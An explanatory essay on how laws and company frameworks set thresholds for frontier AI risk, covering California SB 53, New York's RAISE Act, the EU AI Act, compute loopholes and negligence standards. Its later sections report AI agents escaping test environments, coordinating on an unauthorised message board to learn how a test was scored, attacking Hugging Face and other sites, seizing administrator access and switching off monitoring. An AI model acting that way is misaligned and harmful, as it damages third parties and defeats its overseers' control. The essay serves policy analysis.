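A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold might restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk also has common units, such as expected deaths, so a developer can compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Koessler and colleagues concede that a developer could do this using risk estimates without a threshold.

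A company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, whatever that risk turns out to be. A threshold set beforehand by the company or a regulator makes this rationalisation harder. Developers can still look for cheaper or better safeguards, because the threshold limits the risk without prescribing how to reduce it. However, the regulator needs enough expertise to check that the limit has been met.

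Koessler and colleagues discuss three objections besides the difficulty of estimating risk. One is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that no developer could foresee. To address this, they suggest that regulators specify which effects count, perhaps starting with single events that cause large-scale harm. Another is that people disagree about how to value human lives, future generations and the environment.

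The third objection matters most for penalties, because a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates and the uncertainty makes those estimates easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each judge only one stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which gives each assessor less opportunity to steer the total towards a convenient answer. Regulators may also have to make their own estimates.

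They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the project. The company might also have to run more tests. It could even keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

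This is sensible advice for a manager, but it limits what a court can punish. A company that is allowed to weigh an estimate against other considerations has not broken a rule merely because the estimate was high. It would break one if it had a duty to notify the regulator and failed to do so.

### Company frameworks and the EU code

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, and the leading developers have mostly chosen capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

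Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, adding regular risk reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. This brings the policy closer to an approach based on risk itself.

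Anthropic has revised the text several times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. One revision used clearer wording to resolve an ambiguity in the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but the company meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Another revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Because companies can change their own thresholds, a law that punished a developer for breaking its own policy would have to specify which version counted.

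The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives these company policies a role in regulation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, they must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and they can add risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer plans for that tier before the model reaches it.

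Signatories also explain which risks they consider acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. The code doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster, so two companies could follow it faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

### Models that may have crossed a threshold

Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but developers cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

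OpenAI had a similar problem with the biological abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a pass mark based on the scores of human experts. Astra scored above the mark on three, although two of those may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily" and said that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

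One of the three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The test had 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but often declined to answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines may still know the answer, and this raised the score to 90 per cent. In court, the prosecution and defence would disagree about whether to count refusals as correct, because that decides whether Astra passed the test. For three newer tests of more advanced biological abilities, OpenAI acknowledged that setting a pass mark "is difficult" and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

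The clearest case of doubt concerned Astra's hacking ability. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

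By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts had asked the model to break into a widely used web browser. Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards on the day it announced the rating. Crossing the threshold therefore does not breach OpenAI's framework, and a penalty modelled on that framework would also require a finding that the safeguards were inadequate.

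Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later provided stronger evidence. It built a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reported that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI still concluded that the result supported a Critical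 rating for both Astra models.

The combined evidence makes the rating hard to dispute in practice, but in court a lawyer could argue over how many systems count as "many" and whether a network without active defenders is "hardened". OpenAI could settle such doubts by being cautious because the consequence was more security work. It would have had less reason to volunteer the rating if it had carried a fine.

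### Punishing on an estimate

A developer on trial for exceeding a risk threshold would dispute the risk estimate. If the legal limit were HSE's 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the earlier calculation would put the chance that a project is over the limit at 42 per cent for C, 92 per cent for D and 100 per cent for E. A civil court would narrowly clear C's developer. But if estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, the chance would fall to 74 per cent for D and 92 per cent for E. An expert witness could therefore protect a developer just by persuading the court that estimates of AI risk are very uncertain.

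Supporters of risk thresholds can reply that people who refuse to estimate a risk are still setting a threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, even if they never write down a number. If a government permits D because nobody can prove how dangerous it is, people in the town bear a risk of about 1 in 100 that nobody has defended.

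The reply works for decisions about whether a project may continue, because the state must either allow D or stop it, and a rough estimate is better than an unstated one. It is much weaker for punishment, because the state never has to imprison D's managers. British law reflects this difference. HSE uses its limits to guide its decisions, but the offence is failing to do what is reasonably practicable, not exceeding a probability of 1 in 10,000.

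Legislators could instead punish failures that are easier to prove. They could require a developer to obtain an independent risk estimate before training, report it to a regulator, and stop if it exceeds a legal limit. A court would then only need to establish what the estimate was and what the company did next. Some breaches would be as simple as a missed deadline. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed tests. It could not have done this if a statute had set the deadline.

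Such a scheme requires independent risk estimates. If D's developer could supply its own estimate, it could report 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, and a court that looked only at the paperwork could not tell D from C.

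## Measurable stand-ins for danger: computing power, revenue and harm counts

D's developer would find it harder to disguise how much computing power it had used. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which leaves a record in purchase orders and electricity bills. Many legislators therefore now ask how many arithmetic operations the developer used to train a model, how much money the company makes, and how many people an accident could kill, instead of asking whether the model is dangerous.

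California's threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Running without pause, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. A developer can estimate the total before training starts. By a common rule of thumb, the first and usually largest stage of training takes six operations per model weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

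California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses this threshold. When officials review the law's definitions, they must consider whether a company could know before training that the law would apply to it, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders could check the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The word "dangerous" does badly on all three criteria. A compute threshold does well on the first two, but outsiders often have to guess how much computing power a company used.

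In California, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations takes on duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and the state can seek a fine if it neglects them. Crossing the threshold is not itself an offence. This makes a crude threshold easier to defend, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to meet those duties.

### What the laws cover

SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for many different tasks. A specialised weather model would not count, however large it was. Anyone who trains a foundation model above the computing-power threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the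 previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally measured models partly by the cost of training them. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law and gave it the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as oversight laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

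The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations and has no revenue test. It applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and defines that risk by effects on things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, not by a number of deaths.

In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, stop using revenue to decide which developers are large, and add AI that develops more powerful AI to the list of catastrophic risks. The strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

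| Law | Compute line | Company test for the heaviest duties | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Closely follows California |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | "Systemic risk", with no count |
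| California AB 1 (proposed) | 10^25 | Frontier AI research spending above $100 million | Adds AI that develops more powerful AI |

These laws mostly agree on what companies should do and differ more on which companies they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across US and international frameworks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered the companies that supply computing power.

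### The words around the number

SB 53's harm count is less exact than its compute threshold because it is part of a long definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with "no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

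The 50-person threshold specifies how severe an accident must be but not how likely. All five projects, A to E, could cause an accident that kills more than 50 people, so they all meet it. The risk must also be "material", and the law doesn't say how probable an accident must be for that. E's risk of 1 in 10 surely qualifies, while A's 1 in 10 million surely doesn't. C's risk of 1 in 10,000 is as borderline as it was when the word was "unsafe".

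Lawyers could also argue about how to count the deaths. Suppose a model attacks 30 hospitals in a week and two patients die in each. The 60 deaths exceed the limit if the attacks count as one incident, but if they count as 30, each incident has only two deaths and falls far below it. If a criminal glanced at the model's progress once a day, the court would also have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight.

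The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested another of the law's definitions. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which needs no victims, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

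In a test, more than a thousand agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked another company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, but Bauer-Kahan's page on AB 1 says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met it. People who work with the law could not agree on whether it required a report, and changing the threshold's number from 50 to 20 or 100 would not have helped them.

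A state review in November recommended wider incident reporting. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. AB 1 would cover such escapes and require developers to report them within 24 hours, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days.

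### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not cause the problem it is meant to solve, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. A minimum driving age is both, because it bars some careful 15-year-olds and allows some reckless 18-year-olds. Legislators accept these errors because testing every teenager's character would be worse.

There is good evidence that computing-power thresholds can miss advanced models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in abilities. According to a forum post in *backslashN's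 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error. California's SB 53 also counts that stage, so these models do seem to fall below its threshold.

This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and a commenter on the same forum pointed out that Anthropic's most powerful models may well have used more computing power. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release its other models without one. It publishes safety reports anyway, but a less careful company might not.

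Evidence of over-inclusion is weaker, partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the threshold of 10^25 used by the EU and proposed in AB 1. Many newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet a company that trained a similar model today, using the methods of 2023, would take on duties intended for frontier models. However, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the GPT-4 estimate is more than double the true figure, GPT-4 falls below the threshold. A prosecutor would need the company's own records to prove whether the model exceeded it.

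A revenue test also misses some developers. California would not treat a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue as large, even if it trained the most powerful model. A company that had no revenue in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. AB 1's spending test would cover such companies, because they have to spend money to do the research.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier, which the law could miss, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. They said they wanted to avoid burdening those companies in the meantime.

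How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on the consequences for a company that exceeds it. Legislators can set the threshold low and tolerate many harmless models that exceed it if the company only has to file a report. But if managers could go to prison simply for training such a model, people who had endangered nobody could be punished under the same low threshold.

### Staying just under the line

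Suppose a company that has never trained a frontier model earned $600 million last year. It plans to train a general-purpose model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens of text, which would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning would add 2 × 10^25. SB 53 counts both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, 10 per cent above the threshold of 10^26.

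The company's lawyers could suggest four ways to avoid the law:

1. Cut the reinforcement learning to 0.9 × 10^25 operations. The total falls to 9.9 × 10^25, and the model may be slightly weaker.
2. Have another company's model write worked solutions to difficult problems, and train on those in place of some of the trial and error. SB 53 counts the training run and later modifications, but it does not mention the computing power used to write training material.
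3. Download a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and add 9 × 10^25 more. The finished model has had 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the line. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used only half of the total. The state could argue that the earlier training counts as well, but the wording seems to favour the company.
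4. Train a smaller model and let it work for longer on each task. The law does not count operations that a model performs after training.

Suppose assessors estimate that the planned model, like project D, has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. Above the line, the company must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents. If it takes the first option, it has none of these duties, although the danger has hardly changed. All four options are legal, and the company might choose one just to save money, so a regulator could not assume that every model at 9.9 × 10^25 was an attempt to evade the rules.

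Legislators could close some of these routes by counting more kinds of computing power, but some of the added wording would be vague. SB 53 already counts "other material modifications" to an existing model, so lawyers can argue over which modifications are material. A lower threshold, such as AB 1's, would catch this particular company, which would be almost ten times over it and unable to trim enough to get under. But a smaller company planning 1.1 × 10^25 operations would then be tempted to trim its own total.

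### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with an open-ended test of capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capability test or the developer learns that it will.

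A developer above the line can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risks, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. A company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the duties could therefore still be subject to them.

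The 10^25 threshold mainly determines who has to make the case. A developer whose model is above it must explain why the model is an exception, while for models below it the Commission usually has to show why they belong with the most advanced ones. This allows models wrongly included or left out by the threshold to be reclassified, but it brings back the vagueness that the number was supposed to remove. The developer of a strong model at 5 × 10^24 operations has to compare it with rivals' models that improve every few months, and might honestly misjudge whether it had to notify anyone.

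Once the Commission has designated a model, its developer knows that the duties apply, so a fine for ignoring them raises no problem of notice. Before designation, a fine for failing to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold would be much harder to justify, because the developer would have had to apply the open test correctly on its own.

### Regulating companies instead of models

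Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should target large AI companies rather than individual models. A regulator could, for example, select companies by their total spending on AI research and development, then oversee the whole business. Many of the risks that concern them depend on how a company operates, including how well it protects its model weights and how it uses models internally, so a rule that applies to a single finished model addresses those risks poorly. Bank regulators similarly supervise the whole institution rather than waiting for each loan to cross a threshold.

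This approach would deal with most of the tricks in the example. The company could reduce one training run by 10 per cent, but it could not easily hide that it was a large AI developer. Small firms would also not need to count operations to know that they were exempt.

But a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular project is. A small team could fine-tune a powerful public model to help with biological weapons and spend far less than any plausible threshold. Tests based on company size also create borderline cases. Under AB 1, a developer that spends $99 million a year on frontier AI research would escape the heaviest duties, and accountants would have to decide which research is "frontier". SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, which deters one obvious workaround, splitting a business in two.

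The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, uses many measures at once, including a market valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than 500 employees in AI work and training above 10^26 operations. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. A developer would find it harder to stay under several thresholds than under one, but a capability requirement would bring back the disputes over tests and pass marks that arose with GPT-6 Astra.

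A company's size is a reasonable basis for requiring inspections or published reports, because large companies can afford to comply and run most of the largest projects. But size is a poor guide to who deserves punishment, since a fine imposed merely for being large would be a tax.

### Thresholds that regulators can update

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold fails to cover more of the models it was meant to cover. Suppose developers need half as many operations each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, one-eighth of the amount needed to meet a 10^26 threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to halve the threshold every year, and the law would then apply to ever smaller companies.

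Updating the definitions in SB 53 is a slow process. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. People can comment on all three through the input form for the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The European Commission has more power, because Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets it amend the threshold itself to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

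SB 1047 would have given a state agency similar power. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the agency could have set new compute thresholds by regulation, while dollar amounts would have risen with inflation every year. If the agency had adopted no regulation by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force, so the law would still have had a threshold.

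A threshold that officials can change is harder for developers to plan around. Training can take months, and regulators could lower the threshold below 5 × 10^25 operations while a developer is partway through a run of that size. Regulators can avoid this by applying each new threshold only to runs that begin after they publish it, though companies might then rush to start runs before a change.

Changing the compute threshold may not be enough if computing power is the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Loss reflects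 the quality of the algorithms as well as computing power, so it would capture some of the progress that a compute threshold misses.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the training stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking.

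## Open standards: reasonable care, unreasonable risk and public nuisance

Legislators who distrust any single measurement, such as pretraining loss or computing power, can instead require developers to take "reasonable care" and leave a court to decide afterwards what that meant for a particular model. Lawyers call such a requirement a standard, as distinct from a rule, which sets a threshold in advance, as California did with 10^26 operations.

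### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow (1992), an economist and law professor, argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires in a given situation. Officials do this before anyone acts if they write a rule, and judges do it afterwards if they apply a standard. A rule costs more to write, because officials must study situations that may never arise. A standard costs more to apply, because companies pay lawyers to predict what a court would decide, and courts have to study the problem themselves.

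Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often cases arise. Suppose a rule about testing AI agents costs $20 million to research and write, and $100,000 each time somebody applies it. A standard costs $1 million to write and $2 million per case. After ten cases, both have cost $21 million, and the rule is cheaper from then on. But if new technology makes the rule obsolete after three cases, the rule has cost $20.3 million, compared with $7 million for the standard.

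Kaplow's argument supports using standards for most of frontier AI, because few companies train these models, courts have decided hardly any cases about them, and methods change within months. But some situations are already common. OpenAI told California officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. Regulators could write a rule for those tests now, such as a ban on running hacking tests on machines with any route to the internet, and leave rarer decisions to a standard.

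Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also recommend starting with standards, which they call principles. One example is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", whereas a rule might prescribe exactly how to test a model's dangerous abilities. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and expect regulation to move towards rules as knowledge improves. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

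Their advice rests on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They therefore want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how companies apply the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently. Without that oversight, each company would judge for itself whether it was safe under a principle.

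### The Hand formula

A judge still needs a way to decide how much care was reasonable. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The employee responsible for the barge had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the resulting loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

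*B* < *P* × *L*

The owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, Hand concluded.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose each of the five projects could halve its chance of an accident by spending $10 million a year on a better-isolated test system that staff watch day and night. The court values an accident with 50 deaths at $500 million, or $10 million per life.

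| Project | Expected loss per year | Benefit of halving the risk | Does the Hand formula require the system? | Is it required if the cost may be up to ten times the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $25 | No | No |
| B | $500 | $250 | No | No |
| C | $50,000 | $25,000 | No | No |
| D | $5 million | $2.5 million | No | Yes |
| E | $50 million | $25 million | Yes | Yes |

Under the formula, a court asks only whether the developer left out a precaution that was worth its cost, so no one has to decide whether the project is "unsafe". D's developer can skip the $10 million system without being careless, even though D is 50 times over HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths. A's developer would be careless if it skipped a $20 precaution with the same effect.

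So a developer can take every worthwhile precaution and still run a very dangerous project. A court could treat cancelling the project as another precaution, and weigh the harm it would prevent against the benefits society would lose. But the court would then have to estimate what an unfinished AI model was worth.

The uncertainty in the risk estimates also carries over into the formula's result. On these figures, the system is worth buying if the yearly chance of an accident is above 1 in 25. D's true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, so the benefit could be anywhere from $25,000 to $250 million. In practice, American judges ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, and rarely ask them to do this arithmetic.

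### So far as is reasonably practicable

British law gives safety more weight. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

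Courts have never set a number for gross disproportion. HSE has used rough multipliers, from about 2 for low risks to the public to about 10 for high ones. The last column of the table uses 10, and at that multiplier D's developer would have to buy the system.

British prosecutors can act before an accident happens. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum had failed to control Legionnaires' disease bacteria in its cooling towers. The prosecution had not proved that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the possibility of danger was enough.

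The 1974 Act also reverses part of the burden of proof. Once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must show, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers know what precautions they took and why. The court also noted that the offence did not carry a prison sentence. Parliament has since made it punishable by up to two years in prison, which weakens that part of the reasoning.

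A reversed burden would greatly affect AI cases, because uncertainty about the risk would no longer protect the developer. D's managers would have to convince the court that the test system was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and they could hardly do that with a risk estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100. American legislators could adopt a similar arrangement for civil fines, but in a criminal trial the state has to prove every element of the crime.

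### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk in AI bills

California's vetoed SB 1047 relied heavily on open standards. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a developer's models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that changed "assurance" to "care". This shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct. Under the earlier wording, D's developer could have broken the law however hard it tried.

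Under the final text, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly risky models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors, none decisive alone, would have made "reasonable care" easier to apply without setting a fixed threshold. Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, not that its standard of care was unclear.

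The bill also banned using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban. New York can now punish a developer for failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident, but not just for releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

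Neither ban would have covered most of the danger before release, because both exempted training and evaluation. Legislators also did not define how large a risk had to be to count as unreasonable. A developer could argue that a 1 in 100 chance of disaster was reasonable for a model that might cure a common cancer, and a judge would have had little basis for deciding whether it was.

In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it harder for the government to block a model's release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, officials could do so only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not affect the evaluators'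 independence.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have required the government to show a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic told Politico, which had published the draft, that these were "sensible policies", but it promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

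The word "imminent" requires a judgment about timing as well as probability and severity. Suppose a model could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon, but the work would take three years. The risk might be grave and likely without being imminent, and by the time it became imminent, the group might already have what it needed from the model. Courts in child-care cases accept weaker evidence of future harm when the harm is graver. By contrast, Anthropic's draft would have required strong evidence for the gravest harms, even though the evidence would be used only to stop a release and not to punish anybody.

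### The Hugging Face attack

While Congress considered such proposals, California sued OpenAI under much older standards over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

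METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. California alleges that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

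Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued OpenAI's foundation and its business in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state's lawyers pleaded their facts "based on information and belief", meaning they believe them but have not yet proved them. Some facts come from OpenAI itself, and others are in dispute.

| Subject | OpenAI's position | California's allegation |
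|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the attack | Hugging Face told OpenAI about it days later | OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks |
| Safeguards | It has strengthened them since the attack | It deliberately removed protections during tests and did not monitor the agents properly |
| Other incidents | It told the state of more than 80 losses of control during testing | It is withholding details, so the full extent is unknown |
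| Public statements | It has published detailed technical and independent reports | It misled people by promising secure tests and robust monitoring |
| Cooperation | It has engaged constructively with the state | It answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents |

Besides the Hugging Face attack, the alleged incidents include attacks on RubyGems, a repository of software code, and on the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In another alleged incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

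California's main argument is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI allegedly knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". If the state can prove this, it will not need an exact probability. Repeated escapes before the attack would be strong evidence that the chance of another escape was high and that better isolation was worth paying for.

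### Unfair competition

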